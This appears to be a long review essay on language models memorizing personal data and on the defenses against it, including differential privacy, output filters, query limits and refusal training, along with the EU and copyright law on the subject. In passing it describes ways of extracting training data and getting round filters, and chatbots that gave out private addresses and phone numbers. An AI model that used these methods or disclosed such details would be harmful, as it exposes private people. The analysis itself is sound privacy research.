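Developers usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI (2024) included a section on regurgitation in its card for o1, an early reasoning model. The company checked o1's answers, as well as the reasoning summaries shown to users by an earlier version, o1-preview. It found no "improper regurgitation of training data" in the summaries. How reassuring this is depends on how many prompts concerned text the model had memorized, how often OpenAI repeated each prompt, and what it considered improper.

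OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers an agent that searches the web, describes stronger protections for personal information published online. These protections address a different part of the problem, because the agent would look up this information rather than recall it from its training data.

Kini and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for eight groups of models, including o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and marked privacy as untested in all of them. That is too harsh on o1, which was tested for regurgitation, although Kini and colleagues' own tests are different because they put the personal details in the prompt. Some developers publish extraction rates instead. Cooper and colleagues cite the release reports for Llama 3 and Gemini, which use the standard test of whether a model can complete passages from its training data. This test measures recitation but not whether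 the model refuses harmless requests. To judge a model's restraint, outsiders would need its extraction rate and its rate of refusing harmless requests, both for the same version, along with the rate at which it leaks known personal records under attack.

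## What filters and differential privacy can guarantee

Developers can also protect personal data with measures that don't depend on the model's judgement. Data cleaning acts before training, differential privacy acts during it, and output filters and query limits act when people use the model. Earlier measures protect against more people. If a phone number never enters the training data, nobody can extract it, even with access to the model's weights. A filter on a company's chatbot protects the number only from people who use that chatbot.

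### Removing repeated text

Since models memorize repeated text best, deleting the extra copies is an obvious first step. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the web corpus C4 and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. The second model emitted about a twentieth as much training text.

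The deduplicated Pythia models, by contrast, leaked no less than the ordinary ones, possibly because the two teams removed different things. Pythia's developers looked for near-identical documents, as Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) note in *Mosaic Memory*. Removing those leaves in place a paragraph that many different pages quote, which the method used on C4 deletes.

Neither method does much to protect a phone number. Kandpal and colleagues counted only copied passages of 400 characters, so that each was long enough for deduplication to catch. A phone number is about ten tokens long. If it appears on twenty pages with different text around it, no 50-token passage repeats, and all twenty copies stay in the training data.

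Exact matching also misses copies that differ slightly. Shilov and colleagues inserted 100 synthetic passages into public-domain books, ten copies of each, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then used the model's probabilities to distinguish these passages from similar ones the model had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 when the ten copies were identical, 0.87 when each copy had four of its roughly 100 tokens changed, and 0.59 with a single copy. This test detects weaker memorization than extraction does, but it shows that near-copies reinforce one another. Near-copies of this kind are also common. Almost 30 percent of the repeated passages that the researchers collected from the Pile had at least one.

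### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing removes personal details from the training data, usually by replacing them with placeholders. If the tool catches every copy of a phone number, the model can't memorize the number, so no attack can extract it.

*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) notes that details a scrubbing tool misses remain exposed. Even a small error rate leaves many of them in a web-scale dataset such as C4, which contains an estimated 19.7 million phone numbers. A tool that caught 99 percent would leave about 200,000. Scrubbing tools also look for fixed categories, such as names and identification numbers. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) distinguishes these from details that are personal but are not standard identifiers. A rare illness mentioned alongside an unusual job might identify somebody as surely as a name.

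Scrubbing can also make a model worse at handling personal details that users supply. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports a test of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scrubbing tool, on fine-tuning data. The general performance of the model trained on the scrubbed data fell only modestly. But in one set of tasks that supplied personal details and required the model to use them, it gave a usable answer only 64.3 percent of the time, because it wrote placeholders instead of the details. A model trained on the unscrubbed data succeeded every time.

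### How removing one address can expose another

Removing some people's data can make a model reveal other people's, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, each only once. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and collected every inserted address it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the prompts. The new model produced inserted addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing inserted addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

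Retraining changes a model slightly even when the data stay the same, so the researchers also trained five new models on the unaltered data. The models trained after deletions revealed more unique addresses than these five did. The first model had given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, which suggests they were already close to being extractable.

Adding more addresses to the training set also made the model reveal more of those already there, up to about 7.5 times as many. Some of this increase could be guessing, since a model that has seen more Enron addresses will probably write more plausible ones. The study counts any output that matches an address in the data and uses no decoys. The experiments also used small fine-tuning datasets, so the effects may differ in a full training run.

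This is no reason to refuse deletion requests, since the people who asked are better off. But a developer who deletes a batch of records and retrains should test the new model on everyone's data, including that of people whose details the old model never revealed.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

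P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε and then add at most a small allowance, δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, the record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance.

The result could be a particular attacker extracting Jane Doe's phone number from the model. The definition doesn't depend on the attacker's method, so the limit applies to jailbreaks, fine-tuning on other data and direct inspection of the weights. Refusal training and the usual unlearning methods provide no comparable guarantee.

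To meet the definition, developers change how the model learns from each batch of training text. Ordinary training calculates how each record would shift the weights and applies the average. Private training first caps the size of each record's shift to limit its influence, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. The noise also obscures what the model is supposed to learn. Larger batches reduce this problem because the same amount of noise matters less when more records contribute to the average.

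In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee treats each sequence as one record, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the guarantee means for a phone number

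Suppose that a model that never saw Jane Doe's seven-digit number would give it in answer to a certain question with a chance of 1 in 10 million, the same as a random guess. If the number was in one training record and ε is 2, the chance can rise to at most 7.4 in 10 million. If it was in k records, the factor applies k times, so the limit is about e^(2k) × 10⁻⁷. (The allowance δ grows too, but remains negligible here.)

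| Records containing the number | Largest possible increase | Limit on the chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7 in 10 million |
| 2 | 55 times | 5 in a million |
| 5 | 22,000 times | 0.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 12% |
| 10 | 485 million times | None |

For a number that appears in ten records, the formula gives a limit far above 100 percent, which rules out nothing. These are upper limits, so the real chance may be much lower. But contact details are often repeated, and repetition both weakens the guarantee and makes models more likely to memorize them.

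The guarantee is strong for a number in a single record, even against a persistent attacker. Ten thousand random guesses would find the number about 0.1 percent of the time, and the guarantee limits an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts on the model to succeeding at most about 0.7 percent of the time.

The definition of a record therefore matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. In the worst case, this repetition raises the limit for a number on a single web page from 7 in 10 million to 12 percent. Most of the source datasets contributed each document fewer than three times, which keeps the limit near 5 in a million or below.

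In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as a unit where the developer can tell which data belong to whom. A company that trains on its customers' messages could do this by treating each customer's messages as a single record. This isn't possible for people mentioned on the open web, because nobody knows which pages mention a given person. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) raises the same problem for training on prompts, where a person who contributes several prompts has weaker protection than someone who contributes one.

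### Testing VaultGemma

Google's researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount of its training data.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 harder passages, each of which occurs at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, both trained without differential privacy.

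These results are compatible. A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once or a few times, where the guarantee is strong, while the second test focused on text that the guarantee barely covers. Diwan and colleagues did not include comparable passages from outside the training data, so some of the 7.6 percent may be text that any competent model could predict. Still, differential privacy apparently reduced recitation of heavily repeated text by only about 30 percent.

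Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. They could confirm online that details in 2 of 200 answers belonged to a real person. They don't present this as proof of memorization, and common names and standard email formats will produce some matches by chance.

### The price of private training

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019.

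| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. But a large gap on trivia should be expected. Few documents mention an obscure historical fact, and differential privacy limits learning that fact just as it limits learning a phone number that few documents mention, so private training can't hide the phone number and keep the fact.

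A model that knows less may also make up more facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual claims that were correct in text written by models. On AI topics, the privately trained VaultGemma averaged 43.2 percent and Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9 percent. On science topics, the figures were 39.5 and 50.4 percent. Even a privately trained model would therefore need some restraint about making up contact details.

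Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorized earlier stays in the weights, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

### Filters that look for copied text

An exact-match filter compares what a model writes with its training data and blocks copies. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions if they shared about 150 characters with public code.

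In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter for the GPT-Neo models. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token run that occurs in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. Searching the whole corpus at every step would take too long, so they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags something it doesn't contain. They stored only repeated runs, which reduced the 800-gigabyte Pile to a 1.6-gigabyte table.

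The filter worked as designed, but the models still leaked training data. When it blocked a token, the model often made a trivial change, such as writing "&" for "and" or misspelling a word, and then continued reciting. Many of the near-copies that got through were lists of numbers. Copilot's output sometimes got past its own filter in the same way, with changed capitals or spacing, and Copilot also reproduced memorized code when the researchers asked for a slightly different style. In models without a filter, counting near-copies as well as exact ones raised the measured rate of memorization by as much as a factor of two, although Ippolito and colleagues caution that their looser measure may flag text that a person would not consider copied.

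For personal data, length is a bigger problem than near-copies. A phone number is too short to trigger a 150-character filter. A ten-token filter would usually catch it only if the model also reproduced some of the words around it, and a much shorter limit would block ordinary phrases. A filter that looks for the format of a phone number or email address makes more sense, although it can't tell a private number from a company's helpline and misses information without a fixed format.

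Filters can also fail on the service that runs them, as Gemini's did when researchers extracted books from it.

### Blocked names and query limits

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it began to write the name "David Mayer". It deleted its answer and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

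Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the output. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for software developers, so the model could still write them. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It unblocked that name.

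Most of the blocks probably had little to do with memorized data. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery and that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. Guido Scorza's case was closer to a privacy request. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the EU's right to be forgotten on ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name.

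Unlike refusal training, the block guarantees people on the list that ChatGPT will not write their names, however a user phrases the request. But it ignores context. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, as Ars Technica points out, and somebody could stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting a blocked name on it. The block also revealed who was on the list, as refusal by name does, but a model trained to refuse could at least use context to tell one David Mayer from another.

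Query limits and monitoring reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, but they don't prevent any particular leak. A limit helps if the model rarely reveals a piece of training data, but it is useless if the model does so half the time. For the repeated passages that Diwan and colleagues tested, allowing five tries instead of one raised VaultGemma's exact recall only from 7.6 to 9.8 percent, so most passages recalled within five tries were recalled on the first. Limits therefore work best with restraint or private training, which can make a leak rare enough for the number of tries to matter. Monitoring can catch attackers who spread their requests over a long period, but it may miss somebody who uses many accounts or needs only one answer.

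### Four methods against one leak

Few studies test these protections side by side. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, mostly using private records from a Munich hospital. In the largest of these tests, they fine-tuned Llama models to write patients' follow-up plans, using 26,306 German discharge summaries. The summaries contained people's names, which the task didn't require. To test for leaks, they gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first character, then checked whether it completed the name correctly.

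They compared ordinary fine-tuning with four protective methods:

- differential privacy during fine-tuning, with ε of 6 in the main tests
- unlearning after fine-tuning, applied to a fifth of the names and tested on others
- regularization, which applies a similar penalty during fine-tuning
- preference training, in which the model learns to prefer passages with personal details masked over the originals

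The preference training resembles the method in *ParaPO*, but with masked passages in place of paraphrases.

The table shows how many names the models completed correctly, with the number of different names in brackets. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans matched the real ones. Figures for the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models are averages over several runs, and the others come from single runs.

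| Training | Names, 1B model | Task score, 1B | Names, 8B model | Task score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 (15) | 0.523 | 83 (41) | 0.399 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 (14.0) | 0.719 | 48 (29) | 0.739 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 (13.0) | 0.701 | 50 (29) | 0.715 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 (13.8) | 0.700 | 51 (22) | 0.635 |
| Preference training | 31.0 (13.0) | 0.721 | 3 (3) | 0.701 |

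Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduced direct memorization by only about 40 percent, from 45.6 correct names to 27.3. That figure probably understates their effect. The hospital records are private, so the model without fine-tuning can't have memorized them, yet it got 25 names right. It must have guessed them, with help from the first letter and the surrounding text. If so, fine-tuning added about 21 correct names, and differential privacy removed all but two or three of these. The estimate is rough because results for ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs.

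Regularization backfired. In its single run, the 1-billion-parameter model completed 142 different names, compared with 15 in the matching run of ordinary fine-tuning.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, differential privacy made no measurable difference to the number of names, although its formal guarantee still held. Preference training cut the number to 3, far below what the model could guess before fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the records did much worse at withholding names, so forgetting the records can't explain the drop. Preference training must have taught the model to avoid writing names at all. This restraint protects people from correct guesses as well as from recall. The task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701.

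The smaller model revealed more names when the researchers trained it privately and then added preference training than when they used either method alone. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt without supplying the first character of the name. The model gave 107 correct names after the combined training, compared with 91 after differential privacy alone and 42 after preference training alone. The researchers suspect that private training left the model in a state from which preference training could improve it less. They ran this test only once, and they don't claim that their study covers determined attackers, against whom a formal guarantee would matter more.

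## Whether a model that refuses still holds the data in law

Training a model to withhold personal data changes what users see, but it may not change the developer's legal position, because the law can also apply to what the weights contain. European data protection authorities have a test that covers both outputs and weights. In copyright, courts and scholars disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. Under one view, refusal training would matter legally even if the work stays in the weights.

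### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that this depends on the model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and encoded information can still relate to a person even if nobody can read it directly.

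A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, with little or no use of prompts
- the likelihood that someone would obtain the data through queries, whether or not they meant to

Whether a model that refuses still holds personal data in law depends on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract it. National authorities decide each case, considering cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than a public one, though authorities should also consider whether it might leak.

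The EDPB considers that if a developer collected training data unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the violation should not affect the model's later use. If the model still holds personal data, the violation may make its use unlawful too. In that case, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model should check how the developer obtained the data.

Few general-purpose chatbots seem likely to pass the EDPB's test for anonymity. The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if it is designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A chatbot that gives a celebrity's birthplace from memory arguably does this, since even a well-known birthplace is personal data. Training the chatbot to withhold private individuals' phone numbers would not change that.

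### What refusal training contributes

Refusal training makes it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but the EDPB points out that measures aimed at a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, and authorities have to consider both. A developer who publishes the weights therefore gains little from refusals, because anyone can remove them with further training. A developer who keeps the weights private is in a better position, but still has access to them. The test includes means that the developer itself might use, so an authority would have to decide whether the developer is reasonably likely to extract the data. Differential privacy acts on the weights, and the EDPB names it among the techniques that authorities should look for.

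Even for queries, refusals may not reduce the likelihood far enough. The attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues, which the EDPB cites, recovered memorized personal data for $200. A high refusal rate is also weak evidence, because the legal test applies to every individual, and a model can refuse most requests while still giving out a few people's details. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer's documentation does not convince the authority, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

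Restraint may help more than removing data in one respect, because it can stop a model from guessing personal data even where unlearning can't. The EDPB expects evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data, and it recognizes that a model can produce personal data by statistical inference. A correctly guessed email address could therefore count against the developer.

Restraint can also help a developer whose model is not anonymous. The developer can justify using personal data by its "legitimate interests", such as building an assistant. It has to show that the interest is lawful and real, that it needs the data, and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Measures that reduce the harm to those people can help it meet the last condition, and training a model to withhold their contact details is plausibly such a measure. However,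 the EDPB distinguishes these measures from those that the GDPR requires anyway, so a developer presumably can't count one safeguard as both.

### Access and erasure

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to know whether an organization is processing their personal data and to receive a copy. Article 17 entitles them to have the data erased on certain grounds. One such ground is a successful objection under Article 21, which people can make whenever a developer relies on legitimate interests. After an objection, the developer must stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The EDPB states that authorities must ensure that companies respect these rights when developing and using models.

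If Jane Doe asks a developer what data it holds about her, the developer can search its training data for her name, but it can't look her up in the weights. It can only query the model, which will probably refuse if it was trained to protect her. A refusal does not show that her phone number is absent from the weights. To answer honestly, the developer would have to test a version without refusal training and compare the results with those for decoys, since the model might have guessed a correct email address.

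Deleting Jane's record from the stored training data is simple and protects her in future models, but it does not change the existing one. Retraining that model is expensive, and common unlearning methods mostly suppress what a model learned in training. Teaching the model to refuse questions about Jane keeps most users from getting her number but does not erase it from the model.

An authority could apply the anonymity test to one person at a time. The developer would then have erased that person's data from the model once nobody was reasonably likely to obtain them, whether through prompts or from the weights. Refusal training might be part of the evidence of erasure for a closed model, but it would not be enough for one whose weights are published. This is only one possible reading, and a stricter authority could insist that the developer remove the data from the model itself.

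### Two views of what counts as a copy

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model's weights contain a particular text. Their rulings can't settle who may hold a phone number, because copyright protects wording, not facts.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it, whatever the model outputs, because training makes the copy and a prompt only reveals it. The US Copyright Office drew on their work in a May 2025 report. Rijo (2026), summarizing the point in *Explaining regurgitation*, writes that models learn patterns ranging from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text. On this view, refusal training may prevent infringing outputs, but it can't change whether the model is a copy.

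Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will take a more practical approach and find a copy of a particular work in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. They point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that only might produce a work is a copy of it. The statute and earlier cases give little help.

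Cooper is an author of both papers, and the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The earlier one argues from how memorization works, while the later one predicts what judges will do, and calls the likely result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases but had no clients as of July 2026.)

No US court has yet decided the question, but US courts have rejected a broader claim by some authors that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because a company trained it on their books or pictures. That claim would cover every work in the training data, including the many that the model has not memorized.

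### Munich and London

On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorizing them in the model and by delivering them to users. Extracts translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describe the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed" in the models. The judges considered it unnecessary to settle in detail how memorization works.

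OpenAI argued that the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text for patterns, covered what it had done. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the trained model. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, Wyczik objects that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its purpose and undermines the exception.

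The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop both reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The ban on storage matters here because a model that refuses to recite the lyrics may still store them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might comply through output restrictions, filters, licences or retraining. Output restrictions and filters would change only what the model outputs, so they don't seem enough to comply with an order that also forbids storage.

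A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under the relevant law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

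The two rulings that Lemley and Cooper present as opposite answers also rest on different facts. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models held the lyrics, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored no works and never had. A language model that has memorized a novel but refuses to recite it does not fit the London court's description, so the English ruling gives its developer little protection.

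Getty has permission to appeal. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, and a judge said this question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, according to Tobitt (2025). If this argument succeeds, a developer could be liable for how it made a model even if nobody can extract anything from the model. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

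The EU's Court of Justice may also address the issue in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI, which concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises the court not to answer a Budapest court's questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the articles. The opinion discusses the questions anyway and concludes that training involves reproducing protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that it also concludes that the text-mining exception usually permits this if the developer has lawful access to the works.

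The opinion is not binding, though the court often follows such advice. If the court adopts this view and extends the exception to text that stays in the weights, many developers in the EU would have less reason to care whether a model counts as a copy. That question matters a great deal to them under the Munich court's narrower reading.

### What a refusal is worth in court

Two companies might have identical base models that have memorized the same novel. The first trains its model to refuse to recite the novel, and the second does not. Both companies hold a copy if memorization is enough, but perhaps only the second does if the work must also be straightforward to extract. In that case, refusal training would change the first company's legal position even though its model still has the novel memorized. Unlearning the novel completely would have the same legal effect, but it is harder and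 might make the model less useful.

The tests on *Harry Potter* show how hard it would be to draw the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro recited most of the book without a jailbreak, which looks like a clear case, but Ahmed and colleagues got only a little of it from GPT-4.1 after thousands of attempts. A court would have to decide how many attempts are too many, and whether an automated attack that costs a few dollars counts as easy.

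The answer could also change while the weights stay the same. Extraction becomes easy if researchers publish an inexpensive attack, and hard again if the company blocks it. Customers can also undo the model's restraint by fine-tuning it, as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed with GPT-4o. A test based on ease of extraction therefore needs to specify who is extracting the data and with what access.

OpenAI already relies in court on how rarely its products reproduce text verbatim. In September 2026, it asked the judge in the New York Times case to rule in its favour without a trial. According to Rijo, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates for their clients' articles. They also ran more than 250 million prompts on non-public models and on versions without the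 usual chat product around them, and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works in the case.

The 0.00012 percent figure measures propensity, and most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with news articles. It is relevant to how much users' conversations harmed the publishers, but it is weak evidence about what the weights contain, because chat training can lower it without removing anything from them. The larger experiment tests capability better, and its results also suggest that most of the articles were hard to extract.

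Refusals could help a developer even in Munich, because claimants have to prove that a model has memorized their work. In a later case against the music generator Suno, the same court accepted one matching output per song as sufficient proof, provided that neither chance nor the user's prompting explained the match. Conventus Law reports that the court distinguished repeating a neutral prompt from steering the model with suggestive ones. If a model refuses every neutral request, claimants may need a jailbreak, and the developer could argue that the jailbreak steered the output. But a prompt can't be the source of several pages of a novel if it doesn't contain them.

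This incentive is weaker for personal data, because the EDPB's test includes direct extraction from the weights. In practice, its strength will depend on how authorities check. If they only send prompts to a developer's chatbot, the developer can satisfy them with refusals. If they ask the developer for results from the base model, or from a copy it has fine-tuned to stop refusing, it would have to show that the data are hard to obtain without the refusals.

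## The argument for training restraint, premise by premise

The argument for training models to withhold personal data has four premises:

1. Useful models will hold some personal data, whatever developers do before training.
2. A meaningful share of exposure comes from ordinary or low-effort requests.
3. Training lowers that exposure at a tolerable cost.
4. Training does not weaken stronger protections or hide the problem.

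If all four premises hold, developers should train models this way, as one layer of protection among several. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* lists fine-tuning models to reject requests for private information alongside other measures, such as having experts probe the models for privacy risks. Ivan Habernal, who studies privacy in language models, argued in an October 2026 keynote that one technical fix is rarely enough to protect information in models, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*.

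### Whether models have to hold personal data

For well-known people, the premise is almost certainly true, since a model that can output the name of a novel's author holds personal data in the legal sense. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested what 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters had stored about 200 people. The test checked whether a model gave the true fact about a person a higher probability than false alternatives, across several wordings. Models had stored more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had stored more than smaller ones.

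Restraint is mainly meant to protect private people's contact details, and nobody proposes training models to withhold a novelist's name. A critic can object that developers could instead mask contact details before training. The model would lose very little, because it could look up the few details that users need.

Masking would help a great deal, but it would miss some details. A tool that misses one copy of an oddly formatted phone number will probably miss the other copies too, so some of the numbers left in the data will be repeated, and models memorize repeated text best. Masking also can't help with models that are already trained. The premise therefore still holds, though it is weakest for contact details and doesn't justify skipping the cleaning.

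Even if the premise were false, restraint would still be useful against guessing and lookup.

### Whether ordinary requests expose people

In August 2026, a woman messaged a Spanish engineer on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy, because Gemini had given her his number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026) calls him Fernando in *El extraño caso del hombre*. By October, Fernando had received at least eight such calls and messages, including questions about a used mountain bike, an order of mangos and car cleaning. Most of the mistakes he could trace were Gemini's, but ChatGPT had also given his number to a man looking for work as a cook. The callers also lost some privacy. One woman sent Fernando an enquiry about a gynaecological treatment, with her name and photograph attached.

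It is unclear where the models got the number. Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, reports that Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are retrieving it from web pages that associate it with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that a model could have generated it without retrieving any such record. Two companies' models gave out the same number, which points to a shared source on the web. But the businesses included a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant, and one former owner is unlikely to have been all three.

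Other incidents involve private information that a chatbot probably looked up. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the privacy organization EPIC, discusses a test in which the technology site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were as simple as a name and the word "address". Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 people and current work addresses for four others. It attributed at least some of the home addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information.

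These incidents show that ordinary requests expose people, but none of them clearly involves memorized data. Experiments provide better evidence of memorized output, but the amounts are small. Only 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's ordinary output was copied text in Nasr and colleagues' test, and most of what base models recite unprompted is boilerplate. The premise is well supported for personal data in general but only weakly supported for training data. News reports can't show how common such exposure is. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) mentions ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, which may provide better evidence.

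The incidents also affect what developers should train for. The woman who wanted a refund asked for a pharmacy's number, so a model trained only to recognize extraction attempts would have had no reason to refuse her. Training the model to give only phone numbers it had found on the business's own website would have helped more.

Restraint can hinder some people who intend serious harm, because somebody can be determined to find a former partner without knowing how to attack a language model. Sherman points out that abusers have used data brokers for decades to find their victims, often for a few dollars. An abuser may well begin by typing a name and the word "address", and a model can easily refuse that request. This weakens the objection that careless answers matter less than determined attackers, who cause the worst harm and whom restraint doesn't stop.

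### Whether training is worth its cost

Training can considerably reduce exposure of training data, at least while the company controls the model. ChatGPT, for example, completed only 3.5 percent of passages that researchers knew it had memorized. How much usefulness a model loses depends on what it learns to withhold. One model that learned to refuse questions about particular people lost about a third of its correct answers about everyone else. Learning to withhold private phone numbers should reduce usefulness much less.

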